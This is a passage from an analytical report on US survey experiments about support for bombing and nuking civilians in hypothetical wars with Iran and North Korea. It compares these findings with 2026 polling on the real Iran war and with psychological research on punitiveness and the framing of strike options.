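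The replication also contains good evidence for Sagan and Valentino's view that support for noncombatant immunity is shallow. If 80 percent of a group agree that attacking civilians is wrong and 46 percent choose to do it, at least 26 percent must have chosen an attack they consider wrong. If 80 percent knew the law and 45 percent of them preferred the strike, about 36 percent of respondents chose an attack they knew to be illegal. Most Americans accept the rule when asked about it, but a large minority will set it aside within minutes to save 20,000 soldiers.

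### Answers in people's own words

Carpenter and Montgomery asked one more group to write, in their own words, what they would do if they were president. Only 34 percent wanted to bomb the city. Just under half, by the researchers' own account, rejected both the bombing and the ground war (the university's press summary says "most"). These respondents proposed withdrawing, negotiating or bombing only military targets, and some wrote that the country should never have got into the war.

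At most about a fifth of this group wanted to continue the ground war, compared with 43 percent in the forced choice. Letting people answer freely therefore cut support for the ground war by more than half and support for the strike by about 40 percent. Sagan and Valentino had earlier added a diplomatic deal as a third option, and it also took more support from the ground war than from the strike. Both results suggest that many people who pick the ground war in a forced choice, and a fair number of those who pick the strike, actually want a way out.

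Forcing the choice has some merit. A person who writes "negotiate" has not said what the country should do if the talks fail, which is often when governments consider terrible options. When Sagan and Sinclair pressed people about Hiroshima in 2024, 82 percent of those who had first wanted a harmless demonstration ended up supporting attacks on cities. Some respondents who refused both options in the Iran story would probably have moved the same way if pressed.

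The dilemma in the story exists only because the United States insists on unconditional surrender. A president can change that demand, as the American government partly did in August 1945. Carpenter and Montgomery also reject the premise that destroying a city would end the war. Their respondents were therefore doing more than avoiding a hard question when they proposed alternatives. A forced choice can measure how people weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives when there are no other options, but it is a poor guide to how many would want the strike in a war where there were.

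The written answers also bear on whether supporters of the strike wanted revenge. In the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Americans "Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians"?*, Carpenter reports that only 12 percent of those who preferred to target civilians gave reasons like "bomb them all". The share fell to 6 percent when the question itself was open. But people don't always admit to vengeful motives, and the better evidence for them was that support for the strike was linked to support for the death penalty. Carpenter had not examined that link. She replied that support for the death penalty was at a historic low, which does not explain why the people who still favour it are so much more willing to bomb a city.

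### What the surveys do to respondents

A survey about war crimes may also change what people believe about them. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) tested this in *Breaking Bad?* by asking some respondents whether bombing civilians was legal before they read the Iran scenario, and others afterwards. Those asked afterwards were much more likely to call it legal, according to UMass Amherst. Carpenter and colleagues also found that telling people about earlier survey results can increase support for war crimes.

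One explanation is that people who have just chosen to bomb a city want to think the law permits it, much as many supporters of the strike on Mashhad blamed its inhabitants. But respondents may also have inferred that the attack was legal because the Joint Chiefs of Staff present it as one of two options, and a reader could reasonably assume that generals would not offer the president an illegal one.

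This makes it even harder to interpret the 27-point gap between people who knew the law and those who didn't. If considering the strike can change what people say about the law, some people may have got the legal question wrong because they favoured the strike. Teaching them the law would then have less effect than the gap suggests.

The surveys themselves probably do little harm, because each reaches only a few thousand people and a brief exercise is unlikely to change anyone's beliefs for long. News reports about the surveys reach far more people. Carpenter worries that readers who learn that most of their compatriots would accept a massacre will find it easier to accept one themselves.

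Question order also affects the answers, which makes it hard to say which version of the survey is neutral. Respondents who think about ethics first are less willing to bomb the city, while those who consider the bombing first are more likely to call it legal. Most people have probably never thought about whether to destroy an Iranian city, so they may have no settled view for a better questionnaire to find. They may be weighing a wish to save soldiers against a belief that killing civilians is wrong, and answering according to whichever they were just reminded of.

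### Sagan and Valentino's reply

The two teams debated the replication in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (*International Security*, 2020). Sagan and Valentino restated their original conclusion, which was about Americans "when provoked, and in conditions where saving U.S. soldiers is at stake". They added that they had found the results deeply troubling and had themselves proposed that researchers look for interventions that might blunt the public's instincts.

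This is a good answer to the findings about ethics and law. Asking people whether it is wrong to attack civilians is an intervention of that kind. The fall in support from 57 to 46 percent shows that it works, but not that Sagan and Valentino were mistaken about people who had received no reminder. If anything, the norm seems fairly shallow if support is 11 points higher when nobody mentions it.

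Carpenter and Montgomery's best response is that in a real crisis, generals, members of Congress and human rights groups would remind people of the laws of war. Washington Monthly also expected foreign policy elites to speak out as soon as anyone seriously proposed a nuclear strike. As Montgomery put it, "Norms matter when they are invoked." But a president who wanted the strike would argue for it, and so would his supporters. The replication prompted respondents to think about only one side of that argument, so it can't show how much of the 11-point drop would remain after a presidential address about saving American lives.

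Pointing to the conditions in the original claim is a weaker answer to the objection about forced choice. Even Americans who are provoked and worried about their soldiers might not prefer the strike when they have other options, as Sagan and Valentino's own experiment with a diplomatic deal showed. The critics seem to measure public preferences more realistically here, although a large group, about a third, still chose the strike.

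The replication provides less evidence about the nuclear taboo, because it repeated only the conventional version. Most of the opposition to a nuclear attack on Mashhad came from people who would have opposed a conventional one too, so reminders about civilians would probably lower support for nuclear strikes as well. By the end of the exchange, the two teams agreed that such research should aim to find out how to strengthen the norms.

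### A preventive strike on North Korea

While Carpenter and Montgomery were preparing their replication, Sagan and Valentino had begun asking about an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?*, Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) surveyed a representative sample of 3,000 Americans through YouGov in February 2019. Respondents read that North Korea had resumed testing a missile that could carry nuclear warheads to the continental United States, and that officials in Washington were considering a large "preventive" air strike to destroy its nuclear arsenal before North Korea could use it.

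Six groups read different versions. In the simplest, a conventional strike had a 90 percent chance of success. If it failed, North Korea could kill up to 13,500 Americans and 305,000 South Koreans in retaliation. A second version also put three American cities at risk, which could add 300,000 American deaths, and a third kept that risk and cut the chance of success to 50 percent. Each conventional strike would kill 5,000 North Korean civilians and 10,000 soldiers.

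Two other groups read about nuclear strikes with a 90 percent chance of success. One strike would kill the same 15,000 North Koreans as the conventional attack, while the other would kill 1 million civilians and 100,000 soldiers. The last group read that North Korea had already attacked an American warship and killed 46 sailors, as in the sinking of the South Korean ship *Cheonan* in 2010.

In every version where North Korea had not attacked first, most respondents preferred not to strike. Thirty-three percent preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 people, and 50 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. Neither preference nor approval changed significantly when the death toll rose to 1.1 million. After the attack on the warship, 52 percent preferred a massive conventional response and 59 percent approved of one. If North Korea invaded the South, 69 percent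 favoured using conventional forces to help defend it.

Provocation clearly mattered. Support for a conventional strike seems not to have exceeded about 41 percent in any version without an attack on Americans, so the deaths of 46 sailors raised it by at least roughly ten points. This is some evidence for Preble's doubts about wars that the United States starts. The nuclear strikes on North Korea were also much less popular than the one on Mashhad, but who attacked first can't explain the whole gap because the two stories differ in many other ways. In the Korean story, the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and no American army was stuck in a ground war.

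Respondents seem to have reacted more to the strike's chance of success than to the number of deaths, even when the deaths were American. A 10 percent chance of losing 13,500 Americans means 1,350 expected deaths. Putting three cities at risk raised this to about 31,000, yet support for the strike rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be random. Cutting the strike's chance of success to 50 percent raised expected American deaths to roughly 157,000, and only then did preference for the strike fall, from 41 to 23 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to treat respondents' indifference to the size of the North Korean death toll purely as contempt for foreign lives.

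That indifference is also an average of two opposite reactions. Among people who opposed the death penalty, preference for the nuclear strike fell from 26 to 7 percent when it would kill 1.1 million people instead of 15,000. Among those who favoured the death penalty, it rose from 38 to 49 percent, although the rise could be due to chance. If just under 60 percent of respondents favoured the death penalty, as these percentages imply, the two shifts would almost cancel out. Overall support in such surveys can therefore stay the same even when many respondents care a great deal about the number of victims.

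Some of the support rested on false beliefs about weapons. In a version of the survey that gave no odds of success, a third of respondents thought a conventional strike had at least a 75 percent chance of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, has said there is no conceivable way to do this from the air, since nobody knows where all the weapons are. Seventy-four percent of respondents thought American defences would be likely to shoot down three incoming nuclear missiles. Those who thought the strike very likely to succeed were three times as likely to prefer it. This makes it hard to read the answers as moral attitudes, because a person might support the strike only because they believed it would work and do Americans little harm.

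### The third who said yes and the majority who said no

Haworth, Sagan and Valentino called their results both reassuring and disturbing, but wrote most forcefully about the "large hawkish minority" and the public's "shocking willingness to support the killing of enemy civilians". Carpenter replied that they should have stressed the large majority who did not want a strike. Both descriptions accurately reflect what respondents preferred, since a third wanted the nuclear strike and two-thirds did not.

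Carpenter went too far, though, in writing that 77 percent of Americans opposed killing civilians whatever the weapon. That figure seems to come from the version in which a conventional strike had only an even chance of success, and 23 percent preferred the strike. Many of those opposed were presumably worried about American cities. Because the strike was aimed at a nuclear arsenal, people could also support it without rejecting noncombatant immunity, as with the laboratory in Syria.

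The approval figures are a better reason for concern than the preference figures. Half of the public said they would approve of a preventive nuclear strike that killed 15,000 people. If that is right, a president who ordered one would face a divided public rather than general opposition. Haworth and her colleagues attribute the 17-point gap between preference and approval to a "rally 'round the flag" effect, in which people support their president during an international crisis.

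*A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, blames journalists for headlines that reported only the alarming results. It also objects that the story used in the survey made war seem unavoidable. The story ended by warning that military action would become less effective as North Korea's arsenal grew, and it did not mention diplomacy or the American threat of retaliation. One supporter of the strike explained that without it there was a "100 percent chance of future attack". Most experts, by contrast, expect North Korea to avoid a nuclear war that would destroy its government.

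When the researchers asked about deterrence, however, 63 percent of respondents said that the threat of devastating retaliation could deter Kim Jong Un from using nuclear weapons. Most also thought the best target for such a threat was Kim's own survival and power, not the North Korean population. The story probably led some of them to overlook what they already believed about deterrence, much as the Iran story may have led people to overlook the law.

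Ordinary polls had not produced a clearer answer. In August 2017, 50 percent of respondents told CNN that they favoured military action against North Korea in response to its missile programme. A month later, 58 percent told Gallup that they would favour it if diplomacy and sanctions failed. But when the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about specific actions, only 40 percent supported air strikes on nuclear facilities and 28 percent supported sending troops. 38 North quotes the sociologist Herbert Gans's observation that "polls are answers to questions rather than opinions". None of these questions included an estimate of the deaths. In a survey experiment, everyone in a group at least responds to the same war, even if the researchers' choice of war affects the answer.

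### The war with Iran in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and President Trump announced "major combat operations". The strikes killed top military leaders and Ayatollah Khamenei, whom Sagan and Valentino's hypothetical peace deal would have spared. Pollsters could now ask Americans about an actual war with Iran instead of the hypothetical one that surveys had used for a decade.

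The public was sceptical of the war from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) describes the first poll, by Morning Consult, as the most favourable to the president, and even that found the country about evenly split. A week into the war, 56 percent opposed the military action and 44 percent supported it in the NPR/PBS News/Marist poll, according to Michigan Public's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University found 53 percent of registered voters opposed and 40 percent in favour. In the same survey, 74 percent opposed sending ground troops, according to Israel365 News' *Poll* (2026). Fortune (2026) found signs in the early polls that Republicans, who mostly supported the war, were also wary of ground troops.

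The Iran scenario forces respondents to choose between two options in a ground invasion that is already under way, but three-quarters of actual voters did not want one to begin. Many would presumably reject both options if they could, as nearly half of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents did when they answered in their own words.

The war did not become more popular as it went on. In late April, 61 percent of Americans said that using military force against Iran had been a mistake, according to Ipsos' *Americans split on what they think the U.S. should do next* (2026). Forty-eight percent wanted a peace deal even if its terms were worse for the United States, while 46 percent wanted to push for a better deal even if that meant more fighting. The Associated Press' *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted* (2026) reports that at the end of July, most Americans said the war had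 not been worth fighting. In late September, YouGov's *Deal or annihilation?* (2026) still found no consensus on how to end it.

Someone can think a war is a mistake and still want to win it, so these figures don't contradict the hypothetical surveys. The even split over a peace deal is close to Sagan and Valentino's finding that 41 percent accepted one when it was offered.

### The threat to "a whole civilization"

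The closest thing to a question about mass killing concerned a social media post by Trump. On April 7, he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make an agreement. A ceasefire followed. Later that month, pollsters for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans for their reaction to the post. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 76 percent reacted negatively and 21 percent positively. The full survey covered 2,560 adults, with a margin of error of two points, or just under three for questions that only half of them answered, according to Ipsos (2026).

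This result supports Carpenter and Montgomery less strongly than it first appears to. Nearly 60 percent of respondents would have approved of killing 2 million people in Mashhad, while barely a fifth reacted well to a real threat against the whole country. But people were judging a social media post, and could dislike it because it was reckless, because it embarrassed the country or because they disliked Trump. They also answered after a ceasefire, knowing that the threat had not been carried out. And the post mentioned no benefit from the killing, whereas the strike on Mashhad would have saved 20,000 American soldiers.

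The post divided Republicans. Among those who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, 57 percent reacted positively, while 79 percent of other Republicans reacted negatively. Overall, a slim majority of Republicans disliked the post (Good Morning America 2026). The 2019 survey had found a similar pattern. Most Trump supporters preferred to attack North Korea in every version except the one where a strike had only an even chance of success, and even in that version 44 percent did, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. So the hypothetical survey identified fairly well which Americans would be most receptive to a real threat of this kind, though it can't show how many would support carrying it out.

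### Differences between the war and the story

The 2026 war was a poor test of the Iran scenario. Iran attacks first in the scenario, but the United States and Israel attacked first in the war. The North Korea survey suggests that this difference alone could account for a large difference in support. American losses were also far smaller in the real war, and there was no ground campaign that a devastating strike could have cut short.

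The public also had other reasons to dislike the war. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil travels, and petrol prices rose. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May, listed by the Jewish Virtual Library, 64 percent said the conflict had a great deal of responsibility for the increase, and 22 percent said a fair amount. The University of Maryland (2026) notes that news reports mostly attributed the war's unpopularity to these prices. People who opposed the war because of petrol prices were not expressing a view about noncombatant immunity.

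Above all, nobody presented the public with a nuclear option. Trump's threat did not name a weapon, and the main polls asked about the actual war, which involved conventional strikes and the possible use of ground troops. The polls provide little evidence about whether Americans would have objected more to a nuclear attack than to an equally deadly conventional one.

The war casts some doubt on the rally effect that Haworth, Sagan and Valentino saw in their approval figures. The University of Maryland found no such rally in 2026. Trump's approval rating began to fall again in late July, after strikes by both sides had killed several Americans. His tariffs and the use of lethal force against protesters at home, however, make it hard to isolate the effect of the war. A president responding to a surprise attack might still get a rally. But if many people support a hypothetical president's decision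 because they imagine a country united behind it, surveys will overstate the approval a real president could expect after starting a war most of the public did not want.

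## Why some people choose the strike: psychological studies since 2020

The 2026 polls measured how many Americans opposed a war with Iran, but not why some people would be willing to destroy an Iranian city. The best clue came from the 2015 survey, in which people who favoured executing murderers were about twice as likely as others to support bombing Mashhad. Psychologists have since tried to explain why views on criminal justice predict views on how to end a war. They have also studied how people respond to the number of deaths and to the options they are given.

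### Violence that feels right

In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) gave the two nuclear versions of the Iran scenario to 444 Americans in August 2019. The researchers also asked about the death penalty, a strict abortion law, gun ownership and raids on immigrants, and gave each person a point for every answer they considered punitive. Fewer than 10 percent of people with no points approved of the nuclear strike, compared with 66 percent of those with all four.

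Slovic and his co-authors explain this with the idea of "virtuous violence", which they take from a 2014 book by Alan Page Fiske and Tage Shakti Rai. Fiske and Rai argue that people commit violence because they believe it is morally right. On this view, people who support the strike believe it is right because the victims deserve punishment or because the attack protects people who deserve protection.

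The survey gives this idea some support. Among respondents who called the strike ethical and also held Iran's leaders responsible for the civilian deaths, 87 percent approved of it and 89 percent favoured the death penalty. But only 38 percent of Republicans and 6 percent of Democrats gave both answers. By these figures, slightly more than half of the people who approved of the strike gave both. The rest presumably doubted that it was ethical or that Iran's leaders were to blame, and approved anyway. People may also have judged the strike ethical after they had chosen it, as may have happened with the blame that supporters put on Iranians in 2015.

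Approval also depended on how distant people felt from Iranians. Respondents picked one of five pairs of circles to show how close they felt, and 47 percent of those who picked circles that didn't touch approved of the strike, compared with 7 and 12 percent of those who picked the two closest pairs. On another scale, about half of respondents rated Iranians as less than fully evolved human beings. Slovic and colleagues doubt that so many people literally believe this, and suggest that respondents may just have been expressing dislike.

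A forced choice between two terrible options could have created some of these links, so the researchers ran another survey based on a real decision. In June 2019, President Trump called off a missile strike on Iran, which had shot down an American drone, after hearing that the strike might kill 150 people. The survey replaced the drone with an aircraft whose pilot died. Respondents could reject the strike without condemning 20,000 soldiers to death. About 37 percent of the 219 respondents favoured striking the missile base, and the same domestic attitudes predicted support for the strike. Because the target was military, this survey provides little evidence about noncombatant immunity.

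In *Greater Goods*, the political scientists Rathbun and Stein (2020) argue that loyalty, obedience and retribution are moral values too, although much of this research assumes that a moral view of foreign affairs must show regard for foreigners. They add that weighing consequences differs from national selfishness, since a person can count the deaths on both sides. According to a summary by Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?*, people in Rathbun and Stein's data who believed strongly in retribution were more supportive of nuclear use and less sensitive to civilian deaths. Loyalty to the group and respect for authority had weaker links with support.

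If this is right, moral beliefs lead some people to reject the strike and others to choose it, so appealing to conscience will not push everyone in the same direction. It would also mean that people debating the nuclear taboo have been too quick to assume that morality reduces support for nuclear strikes.

### Fourteen versions of the war

In the original Iran scenario, the ground war always killed 20,000 Americans, so the results didn't show whether people would use a nuclear weapon to save far fewer. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and four co-authors, *Texas National Security Review*, June 2026) tested this by surveying 2,957 American adults in September and October 2024 through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer surveys.

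Each respondent read one of fourteen versions of the story. In twelve of them, a nuclear strike on Mashhad would end the war with no further American deaths. The projected American death toll from continuing the ground war ranged from 100 to 40,000, except in two versions that gave no number and instead described the political tension and public opposition the war was causing at home. The strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Every version made clear that the United States would eventually win without the strike.

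| Projected US deaths in the ground war | Preferred the strike that kills 100,000 (percent) | Preferred the strike that kills 2 million (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| 8,000 | 35.5 | 31.9 |
| 20,000 | 45.9 | 35.9 |
| 40,000 | 50.0 | 35.9 |

Support rose steadily with the number of soldiers at risk, which fits Paul's tradition of non-use better than a widely held taboo. But half the respondents still refused the smaller strike when it would have saved 40,000 soldiers, and almost two-thirds refused the larger one.

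More than a fifth of respondents preferred to kill 2 million Iranian civilians to save 100 American soldiers, or 20,000 civilians for each soldier. Some of these respondents may attach no value to Iranian lives. But the story had also told them about Iran's attack on an aircraft carrier and the American deaths since, and they may have been thinking about those deaths as much as about the 100 soldiers the strike would save.

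About one in seven chose the strike even when the story gave no figure for future American deaths. This is a rough upper limit on the share of people who would use the weapon mainly for reasons other than saving American soldiers, such as revenge. Some of the group could still have assumed that a ground war would kill soldiers.

### Why support was lower than in 2015

The versions with 20,000 American deaths closely follow the original 2015 experiment, but fewer people preferred the strike. The share fell from 55.6 to 45.9 percent for the smaller strike and from 47.7 to 35.9 percent for the larger one. Chance is unlikely to explain both drops, but it could account for part of them because each group had only 200 to 260 people.

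YouGov's 2015 sample represented the adult population, while the 2024 sample came from Prolific, with a target of equal numbers of men and women and of Republicans and Democrats. The large share of Republicans should have raised support, but the average age of 41 should have lowered it, because people over 60 had been the most supportive age group in 2015. About 85 percent of the 2024 respondents had attended college, but education made no significant difference in the earlier survey.

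Wording probably contributed as well. When Slovic and colleagues ran the scenario in 2019, only 34 percent approved of the nuclear strike, against nearly 60 percent in 2015. The 2015 answer scale had six points and left the middle four without labels. The 2019 scale labelled every point, so a mildly favourable respondent had to choose the words "slightly approve". In earlier trials, the researchers had found higher approval with the unlabelled scale. Respondents in 2024 also had to choose the words "launch a nuclear strike" before they said how strongly they preferred it.

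A steady turn against nuclear use seems a weaker explanation, because it should have made support lower in 2024 than in 2019. Instead, about 41 percent of the people who read the 20,000-death versions preferred a strike in 2024, compared with 34 percent who approved of one in 2019. Preference and approval are different measures, but individual answers to the two questions were closely correlated in the 2019 survey. Slovic and colleagues also suggest that Democrats in 2019 may have opposed a strike because Donald Trump would presumably order it, but that can't explain the 2024 result, when Joe Biden was president.

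Carpenter and Montgomery also found support for the conventional bombing ten points lower than in 2015, although they used the original polling firm and question. Support in the original groups may have been somewhat high by chance, or opinion may have shifted soon after 2015. Either way, the 2015 majorities look closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle. The results suggest that about half of Americans would choose the strike that kills 100,000 people if the only alternative were losing 20,000 soldiers.

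All these surveys predate the real war with Iran. During that war, the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) found the public reluctant to risk ground troops and troubled by moves that would increase Iranian civilian casualties. Respondents to the scenario must weigh those two concerns against each other, so the war could have raised or lowered support for the strike.

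### How feelings respond to numbers

Slovic is best known for his work on psychic numbing, in which people's distress doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths. One death can be devastating, but few people feel twice as bad about 200,000 deaths as about 100,000. Prospect theory, a model of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, represents this with a curve of felt loss that rises steeply with the first few deaths and then flattens out.

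Suppose, for illustration, that the felt loss grows with the square root of the number of deaths. A hundred times as many deaths would then feel only ten times as bad, and twenty times as many Iranian deaths would feel about four and a half times as bad. The results in the table roughly fit this pattern. Raising the number of American deaths from none stated to 100 increased support by seven or eight points. Raising it from 20,000 to 40,000 put another 20,000 lives at stake, but increased support for the smaller strike by four points and left support for the larger one unchanged.

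The researchers also tested a more surprising prediction, that the same bomb, saving the same number of soldiers, should be less popular when more soldiers are at risk. A strike that cuts American deaths from 8,000 to zero saves as many lives as one that cuts them from 20,000 to 12,000. With the square root curve, however, the felt benefit is about 89 in the first case and 32 in the second, because the curve is flatter at higher numbers.

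The supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* puts the probability that support was higher in the 8,000-to-zero versions at 97.5 percent for the smaller strike and 85 percent for the larger. Given the size of the groups, those probabilities correspond to gaps of roughly nine and four percentage points. The test doesn't isolate the curve, however, because people may also value a complete solution for its own sake, and a strike that leaves 12,000 more Americans to die doesn't provide one. The supplement mentions the special appeal of reducing a loss to zero.

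Psychic numbing should also make people insensitive to the number of Iranians killed, and they were insensitive to it when the number of American deaths was 1,000 or lower. At 20,000 American deaths, though, support was 10 points lower for the strike that killed 2 million Iranians than for the smaller strike. Sagan and Valentino's similar result could have been due to chance, but the two surveys together suggest a real effect of about nine points. Approval has varied less with the number of Iranians killed. In 2019, it was 34.5 percent for the smaller strike and 33.9 percent for the larger. People seem to take some account of the death toll when they make the decision themselves, and less when they judge a decision the government has made.

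Some respondents explained their choice by comparing the two sides' losses. After rejecting 2 million foreign deaths as too many, one wrote, "I think that 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans is ok." But the ratio alone can't explain the overall pattern, because the number of Americans at risk also mattered. Killing 100,000 to save 1,000 Americans was acceptable to 25.5 percent of respondents, while 35.9 percent accepted killing 2 million to save 20,000, although the ratio was a hundred to one in both cases.

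### Adding another bomb to the list

Later in the same survey, respondents learned that the military had revised its plan and found two possible targets in the city. A strike on one would kill 100,000 civilians and a strike on the other 2 million. Everyone now chose among the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike.

Among people who had first read about the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent. Almost all of these supporters now wanted the smaller bomb, including nearly a fifth (169) of the people who had previously chosen the ground war. One person called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

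Among people who had first read about the smaller strike, total support barely changed, going from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. The researchers had expected a decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes an existing one look better. Instead, the smaller strike lost support. Thirty-nine people moved to it from the ground war, but 36 moved the other way, and 45 switched from the smaller strike to the larger one.

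Part of the increase in the first group was reasonable. Someone who thinks 2 million deaths are too many but 100,000 are not will choose a strike only when the smaller one becomes available. In the other group, 31.6 percent chose the smaller strike when it was the only one on offer. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, stable preferences should have raised support in the first group from 27.6 to about 32 percent. The other eight points, roughly two-thirds of the increase, came from having considered the larger strike first.

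The study's strongest evidence that comparison changes people's minds is that 40 percent of one group and 32 percent of the other chose a nuclear weapon, even though both groups had the same three options by the end. The researchers believe that people find it hard to judge 100,000 deaths in isolation but easy to see that 100,000 is better than 2 million. The story may also have contributed to the difference, because a revised plan with far fewer deaths can look like a concession that deserves something in return.

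The effect could matter in a real crisis, when a president would choose from a list that other people had drawn up. An adviser who put a very destructive strike on the list, even without intending to recommend it, might make a smaller one seem moderate. One co-author, Commander Daniel Post, had worked as a nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. The experiment used members of the public with no advisers and no time pressure, so the size of the effect on a president is unknown.

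Of the 169 people who switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, 49 percent said an important consideration for them had been that nuclear weapons should never be used under any circumstances. Among those who chose the smaller strike both times, 30 percent said the same. The people who said this seem to have taken the rule seriously and broken it anyway, much as many of Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents chose an attack they had just called wrong.

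Across both groups, 112 people (4.6 percent) chose the larger bomb even when the smaller one would save just as many soldiers and kill 1.9 million fewer people. A few of them may have clicked carelessly or thought a bigger shock was more certain to work, but many wrote about punishment. One wrote, "There are no civilians in a land that is a proxy terrorist state."

### Punitiveness and party

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* measured punitiveness with eight questions instead of four. Respondents got a point for favouring the death penalty, believing in Hell, agreeing that some people deserve to suffer, or wanting a "mighty leader" to destroy sinfulness. They also got points for conservative answers on abortion, guns, the southern border and Confederate monuments. A score of 0 or 1 counted as low, 2 to 4 as medium, and 5 or more as high.

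Averaged over the different levels of American losses, 10 percent of people with low scores preferred the strike that would kill 100,000, compared with 35 percent of those with medium scores and 47 percent of those with high scores. Support for the larger strike was slightly lower in each group, at 8, 28 and 43 percent.

Punitive people's support for using the bomb depended on the circumstances. Among those with high scores, 19 percent chose a strike when the story left out American deaths, and 42 percent did when it mentioned 100 deaths. Among everyone else, support was 11 percent without the figure and 10 percent with it. The whole effect of the first hundred deaths therefore came from highly punitive people. It took a much larger number to raise support among those with low scores, 29 percent of whom supported the smaller strike when it would save 40,000 soldiers.

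Among Republicans, 43.5 percent preferred the 100,000-death strike, compared with 20.6 percent of Democrats. Republicans were also far more likely to have high punitiveness scores. The following figures show how much of the gap between the parties those scores can explain.

| Punitiveness | Share of Republicans at this level (percent) | Democrats at this level who preferred the strike (percent) | Republicans at this level who preferred the strike (percent) |
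|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3 | 9.9 | 23.1 |
| Medium | 31.3 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| High | 66.4 | 46.7 | 46.9 |

Imagine a group of Democrats with the same mix of scores as the Republicans. If they kept the Democratic rate of support at each level, their overall support would be

0.023 × 9.9 + 0.313 × 33.3 + 0.664 × 46.7 ≈ 41.7 percent.

That is 1.8 points below the actual Republican figure and 21 points above the actual Democratic one. On this calculation, differences in punitiveness account for about nine-tenths of the gap between the parties.

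The estimate is less certain than it looks. The 45 Democrats with high scores account for two-thirds of its weight, and the rate in a group that small could easily have been 10 or 15 points higher or lower. The reverse calculation, which applies Republican rates to the Democratic mix, gives about 30 percent and leaves a gap of nine points, but it depends mostly on the 13 Republicans with low scores, three of whom chose the strike.

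A bigger problem is that the index is partly a measure of being a Republican, because it is built from views on abortion, guns and the border, which are among the issues that divide the parties most. Party therefore unsurprisingly adds little once the index is taken into account, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that the differences between the parties are more psychological than political. Karlsson-Larsson and colleagues use the same eight questions to measure "punitive–authoritarian–nationalist" attitudes, which seems a more accurate name.

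The individual answers don't show whether punitiveness itself explains the choice either. Among people who chose the smaller strike both times, 70 percent favoured the death penalty, compared with 46 percent of those who stuck with the ground war. But support for closing the southern border, which has much less to do with punishment, differed by about as much, at 70 and 44 percent. There is still decent evidence that punitiveness plays some part of its own. In the 2019 survey, support for the death penalty helped predict who would approve even after the researchers controlled for plans to vote for Trump.

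### Women and men

In all ten versions in which the strike would reduce a stated number of American deaths to zero, women were more likely than men to choose it. Across those versions combined, 38.5 percent of women and 27.9 percent of men did so. This supports Sagan and Valentino's finding that women were at least as willing as men to use nuclear weapons in this scenario. However, women's support was often weak, and in every version they were more likely than men to say they preferred the strike only slightly.

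The researchers suspected that women were more concerned than men about the soldiers. They added the two versions without American deaths to test this, and women's greater support disappeared, as they had predicted. Thirteen percent of women and 14.7 percent of men chose the smaller strike, while 12.2 percent of women and 17.2 percent of men chose the larger.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* describes this as a reversal, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The data do show that women were no longer more willing than men to use the bomb. But the researchers ran these two versions about a month after the others, with different people. News events or a slightly different mix of volunteers could have affected the results, though it isn't clear why they would have affected women more.

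In an interview with Scientific American, Slovic said that when American losses were higher, even women with low punitiveness chose the bomb more often than similar men. That is more consistent with a wish to protect the troops than with a wish to punish Iran. But in the 2019 survey, 38 percent of men and only 30 percent of women approved of the strike, although the story put 20,000 soldiers at risk. The smaller sample and the different question may explain the conflict. For now, the safer conclusion seems to be that women are not reliably more opposed to nuclear use than men, rather than that they favour it more.

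### The reasons people wrote down

After their final choice, respondents wrote a short paragraph about how they had reached it. Karlsson-Larsson and colleagues analysed 2,422 of these answers with a statistical model that finds words that tend to occur together. They settled on ten patterns of reasoning and matched each person with the one most prominent in their answer.

| Main reason | Share of respondents (percent) | Ground war (percent) | 100,000-death strike (percent) | 2-million-death strike (percent) |
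|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack invites others | 22.8 | 98.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| It is wrong to kill innocent people | 22.7 | 94.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| American lives are worth more | 13.7 | 5.7 | 84.0 | 10.2 |
| A difficult choice between bad options | 10.1 | 28.7 | 70.5 | 0.8 |
| Humanitarian rights and ethics | 8.6 | 88.9 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Payback | 8.2 | 18.2 | 55.1 | 26.8 |
| A quick end to the war | 7.7 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 5.9 |
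| Fewer deaths in total | 4.5 | 37.0 | 62.0 | 0.9 |
| Avoiding civilian deaths where possible | 1.0 | 58.3 | 37.5 | 4.2 |
| Balancing strategy, ethics and reputation | 0.8 | 70.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

People rejected the bomb for two different kinds of reasons. About 45 percent of those who chose the ground war wrote mainly about innocent victims or humanitarian principles. About 35 percent wrote mainly about the danger that other countries would follow America's example, which was also the main worry of opponents in *Atomic Aversion*. Those concerned about victims or principles might object just as much to a conventional attack on the city, while those worried about America's example might object less, since ordinary bombs set no nuclear precedent.

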